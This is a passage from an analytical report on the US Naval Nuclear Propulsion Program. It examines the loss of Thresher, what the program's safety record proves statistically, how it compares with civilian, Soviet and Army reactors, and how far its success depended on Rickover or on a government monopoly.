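On 10 April 1963 Thresher sank during a deep test dive off New England, killing all 129 people on board. The Navy doesn't know the exact cause. In Sullivan's account, a brazed joint probably failed and flooded the engine room. Spray then short-circuited electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor and cut off propulsion. The crew tried to blow the ballast tanks, but moisture in the compressed air probably froze and blocked the pipes.

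Losing propulsion was especially dangerous at that depth. Thresher's test depth is usually given as 1,300 feet, where the pressure is about 40 times that at the surface. Compressed air that could push 40 tons of water out of the tanks near the surface would push out only about one ton there. A deep submarine therefore has to drive itself upward, using its speed and diving planes.

After a scram, the rules at the time required operators to close the valves that supplied steam to the turbines. Drawing steam after fission has stopped cools the reactor quickly, which can strain the metal and makes the plant harder to control. But the hot water and metal could still have made steam to turn the propeller for some minutes. Once operators had closed the valves, they couldn't reopen them quickly, and restarting the reactor took roughly ten minutes. Thresher reported trouble to her escort ship at about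 9:13 a.m. and broke up about five minutes later.

Critics of the program argue that these rules protected the reactor at the expense of the ship. Raymond McCoole, Thresher's reactor control officer, was ashore the day the submarine sank. He later said he would have left the steam valves open and tried to drive the ship to the surface.

Rickover replied that the procedures were for normal conditions and did not forbid officers from doing whatever was necessary to save the ship. That may have been true on paper, but a program that trains operators to follow procedures exactly can't expect them to recognize an exception within seconds. A junior officer just out of nuclear training had probably taken McCoole's place.

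Other arguments against blaming the reactor rules are stronger. Nobody knows whether the operators closed the valves. Even with the valves open, the turbines needed seawater to cool their exhaust steam. After the Snook incident, her captain and one of Rickover's engineers had warned that a crew who shut off all the seawater pipes to stop a leak would also lose propulsion. If Thresher's crew did that, or if the flooding was heavy enough, a few more minutes of steam might not have saved her.

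Some experts doubt that major flooding came first. Bruce Rule, who had analyzed underwater sound for the Navy, argued from recordings of the sinking that an electrical failure stopped the reactor's coolant pumps and caused the scram. He also argued that the hull stayed watertight until it collapsed. If he is right, the case against the rules is stronger, because the ship would have sunk mainly because it lost power. In both accounts, though, the reactor shut down and the ballast system failed.

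The Navy began releasing the inquiry's records in September 2020, after James Bryant, a retired submarine captain, sued for them. They include testimony, exhibits and an account of the search, during which the crew of Seawolf reported hearing possible sonar signals and banging on metal the day after the sinking. The court of inquiry had concluded that these sounds didn't come from Thresher. The records can't settle the dispute about the reactor because no witness from the control room survived.

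After Thresher sank, Naval Reactors shortened the time needed to restart a reactor after a scram, reduced the number of faults that could cause one, and let operators keep using the remaining steam for propulsion in an emergency. These changes suggest that the program had given too little weight to a ship's need for power, but they don't prove that the old rules sank Thresher, because restart times had already been falling.

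The program doesn't count the sinking as a reactor accident. The ship's reactor may well have shut down as designed, but a shutdown is safe only when the ship can do without power. Rickover's letter about Tinosa shows that he understood this danger, but nobody had authority over both the reactor and the pipes that could flood the ship.

### SUBSAFE

The Navy limited how deep all its submarines could dive while it investigated. In June 1963 it created the submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, to make sure that submarines stay watertight and can recover from flooding. Before a submarine can operate without restrictions, the Navy must have documents proving that its critical parts meet the requirements for design, materials, fabrication and testing. NASA (2002) found that an organization independent of the managers responsible for the schedule also checked compliance.

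The Navy has never lost a submarine with SUBSAFE certification. But according to Sullivan, reviews in the mid-1980s found that past success had made people complacent and that they were starting to treat requirements as goals, much as the Portsmouth yard had treated the X-ray standards for Tinosa.

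## What the safety record shows

Naval Reactors has had no reactor accident since its first reactor started up in 1953, a longer run of success than SUBSAFE's. How much this proves depends partly on what the program counts as an accident.

### What counts as a reactor accident

Defense Department guidance on announcing nuclear accidents describes two kinds of reactor accident. In one, the chain reaction gets out of control and damages the core. In the other, an event such as a loss of coolant leads to a significant release from the core of fission products, the radioactive fragments of split uranium atoms. Naval Reactors seems to use "reactor accident" in about the same sense.

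The definition of a reactor accident is reasonable because it covers the events most likely to kill a crew or contaminate a port, but it leaves a lot out. Suppose a pipe breaks and sprays several hundred gallons of primary water into a submarine, but the crew keeps the core cool with a backup system and the fuel stays intact. The program can truthfully report that it had no reactor accident, even though the water is radioactive, partly from tiny particles of metal that wore off the pipes and passed through the core. The same is true if a submarine sinks with its fuel intact, or if a crew skips its water tests for months, as the Hampton's crew did.

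The program also claims that none of its radiation incidents has ever met the Department of Energy's threshold for appointing an accident investigation board, which is an external dose of 10 rem or more to one person (Mueller, Caskey and Bradford, 2026, *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities*). That dose is twice the annual limit for a worker. This claim is easier to check because it doesn't depend on what somebody considers a "significant" release.

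Jill Hruby, then head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, called the safety record "near flawless" at the program's 75th anniversary (*NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby at Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program 75th Anniversary*). This is more accurate than "flawless" because there have been smaller failures that the definition excludes.

### Reactor-years, miles and doses

At the end of 2024, the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program was operating 97 reactors and had accumulated more than 7,600 reactor-years. A Navy summary printed in The Canadian Record's *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief After 25 Years*, about an August 2025 ceremony, gives a total of more than 7,700 reactor-years from 273 reactors. The ships had traveled more than 179 million miles on nuclear power by April 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026).

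Reactor-years measure exposure to accidents better than the miles traveled that officials like to quote, because a prototype on land doesn't travel and a ship's reactor can have an accident at the pier. But a naval reactor-year is a less demanding test than a reactor-year at a power station, which runs close to full power most of the time. The US government said in a 2006 fact sheet for Japan that the reactors on its aircraft carriers average less than 15 percent of full power over a ship's life, and that ships normally shut their reactors down in port.

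The radiation doses for 2025 were very low:

| Group | Total dose (rem) | Average per person monitored (rem) |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet | 104 | 0.006 |
| Shipyards | 236 | 0.009 |
| Laboratories and prototypes | 25.4 | 0.005 |

For comparison, an average American receives about 0.3 rem a year from natural sources. The shipyard average implies that the yards monitored about 26,000 people, many of whom probably received almost nothing, so the program could lower the average just by monitoring more people. That wouldn't lower the total exposure, which for the fleet and shipyards combined was about 2 percent of the 1966 figure, although the Navy now has 17 percent more nuclear-powered ships in operation and about three times as many in overhaul.

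The dose records are good evidence of everyday care, because every monitored person adds a measurement each year and a careless shipyard would soon have higher doses. They are weaker evidence about accidents, because the better shielding and well-rehearsed repairs that reduce doses wouldn't stop a runaway chain reaction.

Ordinary injuries raise the same problem. *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report* (Mueller, Gang and Petit, 2026) gives a rate of 0.73 injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked at the laboratories and training sites, compared with 2.6 in US industry generally. The gap may be partly because these sites employ many engineers who work at desks. A low injury rate is also weak evidence about the risk of a major accident, as it was at Texas City.

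### How much zero accidents can prove

Suppose each reactor has the same small chance *p* of an accident every year. The chance of getting through *N* reactor-years without one is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup> ≈ *e*<sup>−*pN*</sup>

The chance of a clean record falls to 5 percent when *pN*, the accident rate times the length of the record, is about 3. The record therefore gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 3/*N* on the accident rate. At any higher rate, a clean record this long would have had less than a 5 percent chance.

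The starting figures for 2003 come from NASA, except for the number of reactors then in service.

| | 2003 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor-years without an accident | 5,400 | 7,700 |
| Upper bound on the accident rate | 1 in 1,800 reactor-years | 1 in about 2,570 reactor-years |
| Reactors in service | 103 | 97 |
| Average time between accidents at that rate | About 17 years | About 26 years |

The count alone can't rule out a rate of about one reactor accident every 26 years for today's fleet. That rate is an upper bound, and the true rate may be far lower.

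For civilian plants, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 reactor-years. Naval Reactors would need 30,000 reactor-years without such an accident to show from experience alone that it meets this benchmark. With 97 reactors, that would take about another 230 years. Confidence in a lower rate has to come from the program's analyses and tests, most of which are classified.

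The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant and that each reactor-year is an independent trial. Neither assumption is quite true, because the total mixes reactors from the 1950s with modern ones, and reactors of the same design can share a flaw. The Navy commissioned the first Virginia-class submarine in 2004 and expects the reactor to last 33 years. If the design has a weakness that appears in year 30, every ship in the class would have it, and none of the 7,700 reactor-years could have revealed it.

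### Comparison with civilian power stations

American commercial reactors have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years and had one well-known core melt, at Three Mile Island. At that rate, the Navy's 7,700 reactor-years would have produced about 1.5 such accidents on average, and the chance of none would have been *e*<sup>−1.54</sup>, or about 21 percent. A fleet no safer than the commercial reactors could therefore have matched the Navy's record with moderate luck.

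Even this overstates the evidence, because one accident is too few to estimate the civilian rate reliably. If both groups had the same accident rate and one accident occurred in their combined 12,700 reactor-years, the chance that it happened at a power station rather than in the Navy would be 5,000 divided by 12,700, or about 39 percent.

The result also depends on which civilian accidents count. In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant in Fermi 1, an unusual sodium-cooled power reactor near Detroit, and part of its fuel melted. If Fermi 1 counts, the Navy's chance of having no accidents at the civilian rate falls to about 5 percent, and the chance that both accidents would happen at power stations falls to about 15 percent. Including it makes the Navy's record fairly impressive rather than unremarkable.

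Civilian plants have also improved since Three Mile Island and the reforms that followed. They have operated for about 4,500 reactor-years since the accident without another core melt. The Navy's clean record is longer, but today it is not unique among large American reactor fleets.

Smaller reactors and access to seawater, as well as better habits, could help explain any difference in safety. The damaged reactor at Three Mile Island produced about 2,700 megawatts of heat at full power. An hour after a shutdown from that level, its decay heat would be between 27 and 54 megawatts, compared with 1 or 2 for a 100-megawatt naval reactor. A naval reactor is also surrounded by seawater that can carry heat away.

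Naval reactors have other advantages. One organization controls their design and training, whereas civilian power stations are owned by many utilities and built to many designs. A utility also loses income when its reactor stops. But a ship's reactor has to cope with rolling, sudden changes in power and possibly battle damage, and its crew can't call in a fire brigade. Because of these differences, comparing naval and civilian reactors can't show how much of the Navy's safety comes from technical skepticism.

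### Comparison with the Soviet navy

The Soviet navy used mostly pressurized-water reactors, in submarines with similar missions, and it had repeated reactor accidents. These five are among the best known:

- In 1961 the submarine K-19 lost coolant at sea.
- In 1965 workers refueling K-11 accidentally started a chain reaction while lifting the reactor's lid.
- In 1968 impurities in the liquid-metal coolant of K-27 blocked the flow through part of the core. The fuel overheated, and nine sailors died.
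- In 1970 the reactor of K-320, which was still under construction, started up unexpectedly during a test.
- In 1985 workers at Chazhma Bay, near Vladivostok, lifted the lid of K-431's reactor after refueling. The control rods rose with it, and the resulting explosion killed ten people.

Luck is a poor explanation for the difference between the two navies' accident records. If they had accumulated equal numbers of reactor-years and had equal accident rates, the chance that all five accidents would be Soviet would be (1/2)<sup>5</sup>, or about 3 percent. This figure is rough because the Soviet total of reactor-years is uncertain, but the list also omits several less well-documented accidents.

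It is harder to explain what made the American program safer. Several differences could have mattered even if both navies had questioned their work equally well:

- **Design:** K-19 went to sea without a permanent backup system for cooling the core. K-27 used liquid metal, which the US Navy had abandoned for its ships by then.
- **Manufacturing:** The steam generators on early Soviet submarines often leaked after short periods of use. American yards could draw on a richer industry with better materials.
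- **Schedule:** Soviet leaders wanted to catch up with Nautilus quickly, and yards built submarines before anyone had much experience with the first ones.
- **Crews and bases:** Many Soviet sailors were conscripts who left after a few years, and their bases had poorer facilities for repairs and refueling.

Reactor size probably explains little. Each reactor on the first Soviet nuclear submarines produced about 70 megawatts of heat, close to the output of the standard American submarine reactor of the 1960s.

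Skepticism partly caused these differences. Doubt led Rickover to give up on sodium coolant and Electric Boat to replace Nautilus's pipes. Welds should get better if engineers question every one, so "manufacturing quality" would partly reflect their skepticism. But Soviet engineers who doubted their welds just as much would still have had worse factories and less power to delay a ship.

The Soviet comparison is good evidence for the American program as a whole, including its money, industry and independence. It can't show how much another organization would benefit from copying only the program's habits of review and dissent.

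### The Army's accident

For comparison, the US Army began developing small reactors in the 1950s for remote bases such as Arctic radar stations. One of these, SL-1 in Idaho, was shut down for maintenance in December 1960. On 3 January 1961, three men were reconnecting its control rods to the machinery that moved them. The procedure required them to lift the central rod about 4 inches by hand, but one of them lifted it about 20 inches. The power surged within a few thousandths of a second, water slammed into the top of the reactor vessel, and all three men died.

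Nobody knows why the SL-1 operator lifted the control rod so far. The rods had stuck dozens of times before, and he may have pulled hard on one that suddenly came free. Strips of boron, which absorbed neutrons and helped keep the reactor shut down, had also been flaking off inside the core. The people running the reactor knew about both problems and kept operating it. Under the Naval Reactors rule on unexplained conditions, work should have stopped when the rods kept sticking.

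The design mattered at least as much as the procedure. Withdrawing the central rod alone could start the reactor, so one man's mistake was enough to kill everyone in the building. Designers afterwards adopted a standard rule that a reactor must stay shut down even with its most powerful rod fully withdrawn. On a reactor that met this rule, lifting the rod 20 inches would have breached procedure but probably would not have caused an accident.

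SL-1 also differed greatly from the Navy's reactors in other ways. A manufacturing fault left its boron strips badly attached. It produced only 3 megawatts of heat, and the Army wanted a cheap plant that was simple enough for a small crew to run. The Army was in a hurry to supply distant bases and never had a long series of similar plants to learn from, as the Navy did. Its reactors ran for well under 100 reactor-years in total, so one accident gives a high but very uncertain accident rate.

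The SL-1 accident weakens the argument that American industry or the Atomic Energy Commission's support was enough to keep a military reactor safe, because the Army had both. It somewhat supports the view that known faults become dangerous when nobody has to resolve them. But Naval Reactors also had better hardware, and one accident isn't enough evidence to separate the two explanations.

### Lost submarines

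The United States has lost two nuclear-powered submarines, Thresher and Scorpion, and neither loss counts as a reactor accident. Scorpion sank on 22 May 1968 about 400 miles southwest of the Azores, killing all 99 aboard. The Navy's inquiry couldn't establish the cause. Investigators and later writers have suggested a torpedo that started up or exploded on board, a battery explosion, or flooding. The Navy had postponed much of Scorpion's SUBSAFE work, so the loss doesn't contradict SUBSAFE's record.

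No strong evidence links Scorpion's reactor to its sinking. The Navy has also checked whether the wrecks of Thresher and Scorpion are releasing radioactive material. *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026) reports that expeditions sampled water, sediment and marine life near Thresher as late as 1998, and near Scorpion in 1979, 1986 and 1998. None of the samples showed signs of a release from the fuel. Some sediment contained cobalt-60, a radioactive metal from the cooling systems, but its radioactivity was less than a tenth of the natural level there.

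The samples support the claim that both cores stayed largely intact, but they can't settle the dispute over Thresher's shutdown rules, which matters more for judging Naval Reactors.

If the disputed Thresher case counted as one failure of the reactor program, the upper bound would rise from 3/*N* to about 4.7/*N*, or one failure in roughly 1,600 reactor-years. That would be worse than the 2003 bound of one in 1,800, despite 22 more years without an accident.

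The evidence is too uncertain to count the loss of Thresher as a reactor accident. But anyone who cites the Navy's record of no reactor accidents, by its own definition, should also mention that 129 people died on Thresher, whose reactor probably shut down when they needed it.

### Leaks

Some leaks of primary water also fall outside the definition. In 1973 the submarine Guardfish had one while submerged in the Pacific. The crew surfaced and ventilated the ship, and the Navy sent four sailors to a hospital for monitoring.

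A smaller leak of reactor water, on the submarine Houston, is more revealing because the crew and inspectors missed it for about two years. In July 2008, while Houston was in dry dock in Hawaii, water from a valve splashed a sailor, and the Navy discovered that the valve had probably been leaking since 2006. Houston had visited Japan and Guam during that time. The Navy estimated that the submarine had released less than half a millionth of a curie of radioactivity in Japanese ports. The danger to people in the ports was negligible.

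Mueller and colleagues report that all the Navy's nuclear-powered ships and their bases together released less than 0.002 curie of long-lived gamma radioactivity within 12 miles of shore in each of the last 55 years. Houston's estimated leak in Japan was about one four-thousandth of that amount. The annual total is therefore good evidence that the Navy protects harbors, but it would hardly change if valves on several more ships leaked unnoticed.

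Counts of such faults over time would be more useful, because an organization with thousands of small faults can learn from the trend long before it has a reactor accident. But Mueller and colleagues explain that the program has repeatedly lowered the threshold for a "radiological incident", so more recent totals include smaller problems. They consider it impracticable to judge performance by comparing the counts. Lowering the threshold makes sense for catching faults, but it also prevents outsiders from learning whether the faults are becoming rarer.

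### Who has checked the record

The most substantial outside check is still a 14-month review by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, published in 1991. The auditors read more than 1,700 of the roughly 12,000 original event reports, which was a much better test than accepting the program's summary of them. They found no significant deficiencies and concluded that the laboratories were accurately measuring and reporting radiation doses.

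The auditors could still have missed something serious. If 20 of the 12,000 reports had described a dangerous event and the auditors had chosen 1,700 at random, the chance of missing all 20 would have been about 5 percent. Choosing reports that sounded serious would probably lower that chance, but only if the titles and summaries were accurate. The auditors also examined only sites on land, and their work is now 35 years old.

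A federal health institute evaluated radiation controls at the Portsmouth shipyard for a 1983 report and judged the probability of unreported accidents or undocumented exposures there to be "extremely small". This is useful evidence about ship repair, which the 1991 review didn't cover, but it concerns only one shipyard.

The Environmental Protection Agency has surveyed harbors that nuclear-powered ships use, and its results agreed with the Navy's. Such surveys are valuable because mud and water can contain evidence of releases that nobody recorded. They would probably reveal a large release in port, but not core damage that stayed inside a ship.

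The praise from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board carries less weight. The Board, an independent federal agency, oversees safety at the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons sites, but the law excludes naval propulsion from its authority. In Conway (2002), the Board's chairman, John Conway, thanked Bowman for the program's annual reports and wrote that they demonstrated a high degree of commitment to safety. In Conway (2003), he called Naval Reactors a model program and listed practices worth copying, citing its annual reports and the reports from the NASA exchange. His letters show that an expert found the program's account convincing, but not that the Board inspected a reactor.

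### Secrecy and self-regulation

Naval Reactors decides what counts as an accident, collects the data and publishes the results. Its director, Houston, told the Senate subcommittee in April 2026 that "transparent regulatory oversight" strengthened trust in the program, though much of that oversight comes from the program itself.

The claim of no accidents is most believable for the worst events and harder to verify for less serious ones. The Soviet government concealed the accident on K-19 for almost three decades, but the United States would have found it harder to hide one like that, because many sailors would have been injured, their families could have sued and Congress could have asked questions. Damage to a few fuel elements, with no injuries and no release outside the ship, would be much easier to keep classified.

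Mueller and colleagues list the 73 successful radiation injury claims in the program's history in a table, and argue that radiation exposure justified none of them. In 2020 the program discovered that incomplete data from the Department of Veterans Affairs had left 43 awards out of the table. Since 2023 it has excluded new veterans' claims because it thinks the department is granting them without scientific support. The department granted 128 such claims in 2025.

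The program may be right on the medical question, since 89 percent of the lifetime doses in the 2025 claims were below 1 rem, and nearly all the studies of its workers and submariners have found no link between these low doses and deaths from cancer. One study found that leukemia risk rose slightly with dose. In the notes to the table, the program also disclosed the exclusion and the earlier error. But the table can't serve as an outside check on the program's record, because the program removes awards it disagrees with.

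The environmental record is also different on land than in harbors. GAO's *Environmental Liabilities*, from the same congressional agency under its present name, estimates cleanup costs of $1.3 billion for Bettis, $1.4 billion for Knolls and $1.8 billion for the New York prototype site. Houston put the program's total at about $7 billion. Much of this is for removing old buildings, and some early work at Knolls had nothing to do with ships. But GAO also describes soil contaminated by past spills of hazardous substances. None of this is evidence of a hidden reactor accident, but the phrase "no reactor accidents" does not account for these cleanup costs.

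Naval Reactors could make its record easier to judge without revealing how its reactors work. It could keep lowering the threshold for what counts as an incident and publish a second count that uses a fixed definition. Auditors with security clearances could check that second count against the original reports, including those from ships. Naval Reactors already publishes a long-term trend in near misses for nonnuclear safety at its laboratories and training sites. A similar trend for reactor faults would give outsiders far more evidence than another year without an accident.

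## How much depended on Rickover and on a government monopoly

Even if skeptical habits made the Navy's reactors safer, they may have worked only in unusual conditions. Some people think the habits depended on Rickover, and others think they depended on a government monopoly. If either view is right, another organization could copy every procedure and get little benefit.

### The argument that it was one man

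The argument has three premises:

1. The practices worked because Rickover personally enforced them.
2. He could enforce them only because he had power that officials in his position don't normally get.
3. Few organizations have such a person, or would give one that much power.

An organization without a Rickover would then have the letters, reviews and examinations, but nobody to make people take them seriously.

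Rickover did much of the enforcing himself. Duncan lists 16 to 20 telephone calls that field offices and contractors had to make to him each weekday, for a total of 90 a week, not counting emergencies. A representative with nothing to report still had to call, and Rickover might hang up without saying a word. Every morning he received a count of unanswered letters and the names of the people who owed replies.

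Someone also had to work out what these reports meant together. In one case Duncan describes, a series of minor problems came from a manager who was struggling with his work. Everyone knew about some of the problems, but neither the staff on site nor the engineers in Washington had recognized the pattern.

Rickover's power came mostly from Congress. The Navy passed him over for promotion to rear admiral, which would have forced him to retire. In 1953 the Senate held up the Navy's whole list of new admirals because his name wasn't on it. The Secretary of the Navy then ordered a special selection board, which chose him. Congress also brought about his promotions in 1958 and 1973.

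By 1962 Rickover was old enough for the Navy to retire him. Senator Henry Jackson, a friend of his, warned President Kennedy that the United States might lose its lead over the Soviet Union without him. The Navy was willing to keep him if he gave up some authority, and many senior officers particularly disliked his control over who could join the nuclear program. His allies in Congress helped him stay, but from then on the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission had to agree every two years to reappoint him.

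This protection helps explain his skepticism about schedules, because an official whose superiors can't easily remove him can delay a ship with less risk to his job. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cores and Competencies*, a history of the site where the program had its first prototype, includes a story about a guard who stopped Admiral James Watkins, the Chief of Naval Operations. Watkins asked how the guard would respond if Watkins claimed to be Rickover's boss. The guard said he would know it was a lie, because "Rickover ain't got no boss." Watkins became Chief of Naval Operations about five months after Rickover left, so the story is probably at least partly legend, but the staff liked it enough to keep retelling it.

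Rickover also drew power from his control over hiring, since no officer could command a nuclear-powered ship without his approval. Oliver's *Against the Tide* describes Rickover's struggle to displace the diesel submarine officers, whom many people credited with winning the war. As nuclear submarines replaced diesel ones, more and more submarine captains were people Rickover had chosen and trained.

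Before Rickover had support in Congress, he had a protector in his chief, Earle Mills. In 1948 another captain was already coordinating nuclear work at the Bureau of Ships, and Rickover told Mills to remove one of the two. According to Yang, Mills agreed and put Rickover in charge. Clare presents the story as proof that one person can make a difference, but Rickover also needed a superior who would put up with him.

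### Arguing with an autocrat

Rickover told his engineers to challenge him, but he also frightened people. Edward Beach, a retired submarine captain who wrote the foreword to Duncan's book, called Rickover's leadership "demeaning in the extreme to his subordinates" and listed his tools as "personal dominance, power, invective, and fear". Yet Beach had helped Rickover in the 1940s at some risk to his own career, and he thought nobody else could have done the job so well.

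But Duncan watched engineers argue with Rickover loudly enough to be heard down the corridor. One engineer, furious after a tirade, threw Rickover's in-box on the floor and kept both his job and Rickover's respect. Yang also describes a culture in which anyone could challenge Rickover on a technical matter.

Rickover's other biographers are divided in much the same way. Theodore Rockwell, a senior engineer who worked for him until 1964, wrote an admiring account, *The Rickover Effect* (1992). Norman Polmar and Thomas Allen gave far more weight to his bullying and feuds in *Rickover: Controversy and Genius* (1982). Rickover replied that the man they described could never have achieved what he himself had, because nobody can command hard work or loyalty. In *Admiral Hyman Rickover* (2022), Marc Wortman described him as both a brilliant engineer and an insulting boss.

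Duncan was an official historian who worked in Rickover's office, although Rickover never saw the finished manuscript. The engineers Duncan watched were the ones who had stayed. He acknowledged that others had left exhausted, some of them bitter. They might have described arguing with Rickover less favorably.

The accounts are compatible if the freedom to dissent was real but limited. An engineer whom Rickover had trained and trusted could tell him he was wrong about a valve. A contractor who depended on him for work, or a young officer meeting him for the first time, had much less freedom. Suggesting that he give up some control was probably riskier still. Beach wrote that Rickover got rid of each potential successor as soon as one emerged.

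Some of Rickover's rules let people dissent without much courage. At a field office, assistants wrote their own reports, which went to Rickover with the office head's weekly letter. The head didn't see the reports until the assistants had signed them, and he couldn't change a word. He could cross out a paragraph he considered minor, but only if Rickover could still read it. This rule could work just as well under a milder director. But it helped people report on a shipyard or their immediate boss, and didn't help anyone who thought Rickover himself was wrong.

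Fear also encouraged people to make things look better than they were. Rickover liked to visit the Idaho site without warning to see its usual condition. The staff tried to predict his visits, and groundskeepers picked up cigarette butts and repainted the fire hydrants. This was harmless, but an equally fearful shipyard manager might make his records look better too.

Fear probably did not make the system work. It may have made people prepare more carefully, but the program also needed them to report bad news, and fear made that harder. Rickover partly made up for this by collecting reports from several people about the same work and being suspicious of anyone who reported no problems.

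### The gifts and the forced retirement

No one checked Rickover as closely as he checked everyone else. In May 1985, three years after he left, Secretary of the Navy John Lehman censured him for accepting gifts from contractors. Most came from General Dynamics, whose Electric Boat division was the main builder of nuclear submarines. A Navy board valued the gifts the company gave him over 16 years at about $68,000.

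Rickover admitted accepting some gifts. A few were personal, but according to Duncan, most of the value was in business travel, lodging and small gifts that Rickover gave away, some of them to people in high positions. Lehman found no evidence that the gifts had led Rickover to lower his standards, and the journalist Patrick Tyler came to the same conclusion in *Running Critical* (1986). Rickover had spent much of the 1970s accusing shipbuilders, including Electric Boat, of inflating their claims for extra payment.

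It therefore seems unlikely that General Dynamics bought any favors on reactor safety. But Rickover's independence depended on influential friends, and a company he supervised helped pay for the mementos he gave them. He would hardly have accepted a shipyard inspector's claim that gifts from the shipyard had no influence.

His removal showed another weakness of relying on one person. Lehman announced at the end of 1981 that he would not reappoint Rickover, who was about to turn 82, citing "actuarial" reasons. Beach thought Rickover had taken no account of his own failing powers. Later accounts mention a sea trial of the submarine La Jolla in July 1981, when Rickover took charge of an emergency reversing test and the ship briefly went out of control and sank too deep. Twenty years earlier he had insisted on taking Thresher down in careful steps. The incident raises the question of whether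 anyone on La Jolla felt able to stop him.

In practice, Rickover's reappointments every two years tested his political support. They could have been a regular check on whether he was still fit for the job, but the Navy learned little from them about his judgment.

### Did the model survive him?

About 70 percent of the program's record without a reactor accident came after Rickover left, which is the main objection to the argument that its success depended on one man. According to Duncan, the program had accumulated just over 2,300 reactor-years by the time Admiral Kinnaird McKee took over on 1 February 1982. The total is now more than 7,700. McKee promised Congress that he would not lower standards, though Rickover himself had doubted that the program would succeed without his constant pressure.

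The program's continued success after Rickover has two possible explanations. He may have institutionalized his practices, so that people he never met follow them. Or the practices may have continued out of habit among people who had worked for him and would eventually retire.

Duncan thought Rickover had institutionalized his methods. His evidence was that two years after McKee took over, nearly all the senior people Rickover had trained were still there, and younger people were staying too. But this is also what one would expect if the program still depended on the people Rickover had trained. When he left, his division heads had been in the program for an average of 20 years, and they could have run it his way for some time without anyone else learning to.

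Every Naval Reactors director until January 2024 had graduated from college by 1982, the year Rickover left. Houston, who graduated in 1990, is the first from a clearly later generation. An engineer whom Rickover hired at 22 in 1981 would have turned 65 in 2024. It has therefore only recently become possible to see whether the model works without anyone Rickover chose in the top positions.

Crews changed much faster, and by the early 2000s many captains had joined after Rickover left. It is unclear whether the Hampton case and the cheating at Charleston, which date from about then, reflect a decline in standards. Nobody has comparable evidence on how often crews cheated or falsified logs in the 1960s and 1970s, and the Navy lost Thresher while Rickover was in charge.

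The accident record can't settle the question either, because safety could have declined a lot after Rickover without causing an accident. Suppose the chance of an accident was 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year under Rickover and tripled after he left. The program would still have had about a 20 percent chance of no accidents in the next 5,400 reactor-years.

Williams, a former submarine officer who now heads the National Nuclear Security Administration, wrote in July 2026 that Rickover's culture of personal accountability was still fundamental to the program. His agency includes Naval Reactors, so he isn't impartial. The schools, written procedures and reporting rules Rickover left behind are stronger evidence that the program could last without him, because a less remarkable person could run them. The executive order and later laws also gave his successors an eight-year term, whereas Rickover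 had to be reappointed every two years.

The first premise therefore seems true of the program's early decades and less true afterwards. Rickover needed unusual power to impose these practices on the Navy and its contractors, but his successors have kept most of them going with less personal power. Another organization might need someone like Rickover to get the practices started, or something else strong enough to impose them, such as a law or a demanding customer.

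### The argument that it needed a monopoly

The other argument concerns the program's position rather than its leader. It has four premises:

1. Suppliers accepted demanding standards because the Navy was the only buyer.
2. The laboratories could concentrate on reactors because they had no other work.
3. The program could afford delays because its money was secure and no rival could take its place.
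4. The technology changed slowly enough for people to write detailed rules and learn from decades of experience.

On this view, a company with competitors, impatient investors and a new product every few months couldn't work like Naval Reactors even if its leaders wanted it to.

Rickover learned the value of being the only customer before he worked on reactors. Yang describes how Rickover used the Navy's buying power during the Second World War to make manufacturers follow his engineers' specifications and even lend him their best engineers for free. When one company brought him a supposedly shockproof electrical box, he threw it against a radiator and it shattered. The company had few other places to sell the box, so his rejection mattered more than an ordinary customer's would have.

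The Navy also depended on its suppliers. Duncan lists seven shipyards that built nuclear-powered ships, but by the mid-1970s only Electric Boat and Newport News still did. Both submitted large claims for cost overruns. Rickover could accuse them of fraud, but he couldn't have his submarines built anywhere else, so being the only buyer gave the government much less power over them.

Bettis and Knolls came to work only on naval reactors, so nobody could take their best engineers for a more profitable project. Before this arrangement, the Navy's project had to compete with other work. In the late 1940s, General Electric gave it lower priority than making plutonium and designing a civilian reactor, and the Atomic Energy Commission told the company's managers to put less emphasis on the Navy's work.

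The argument depends less on a government monopoly than it seems to. A private company without a monopoly can also give a group of engineers one job and leave them alone, though it needs money and some self-restraint to do so.

**Secure funding.** These are the latest figures in the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, in millions of dollars. They exclude what the Navy pays from its own budget.

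| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 261 | 469 | 772 |
| Everything else | 1,685 | 1,665 | 1,622 |
| Total | 1,946 | 2,134 | 2,394 |

All of the requested 12 percent increase would go to construction, mostly for a new facility in Idaho to handle spent fuel. Spending on everything else would fall for the second year running. The Department of Energy then plans increases of about 2 percent a year, which would bring the budget to $2.6 billion in 2031.

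The program's money is not guaranteed either. Congress provides it in an annual spending bill, as the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* explains. Funding for the program's own federal staff, who do much of the questioning, stayed at $61.5 million from 2024 to 2026 while prices rose. The 2027 request would raise it to $71.8 million.

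Still, the program is secure in a way that few companies are. If Naval Reactors spends six months investigating a pump, it will have to explain itself to Congress, but the Navy can't cancel the order and buy its reactors from somebody else.

The program's reactor technology changes slowly. The Navy has used pressurized-water reactors since 1955. Houston told the Senate subcommittee that design work on the Columbia-class missile submarine began in fiscal 2010 and construction in fiscal 2021. The lead ship's reactor design is due to be finished in fiscal 2027, about 17 years after the work began. Its funding has fallen as the design nears completion, from $52.9 million in 2024 to a requested $35.3 million for 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* (2025).

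At this pace, an engineer can use what she learned on one class of ship when she works on the next. Critics inside the Navy and the Defense Department complained that the pace was too slow, and that Rickover's control had prevented anyone from developing a smaller, lighter and cheaper reactor. Duncan replied that the program had studied other types, including reactors cooled by gas and liquid metal, and found them unsuitable. The program was judging alternatives to its own product, but its conclusion is more believable because other navies and most civilian power companies also chose pressurized water.

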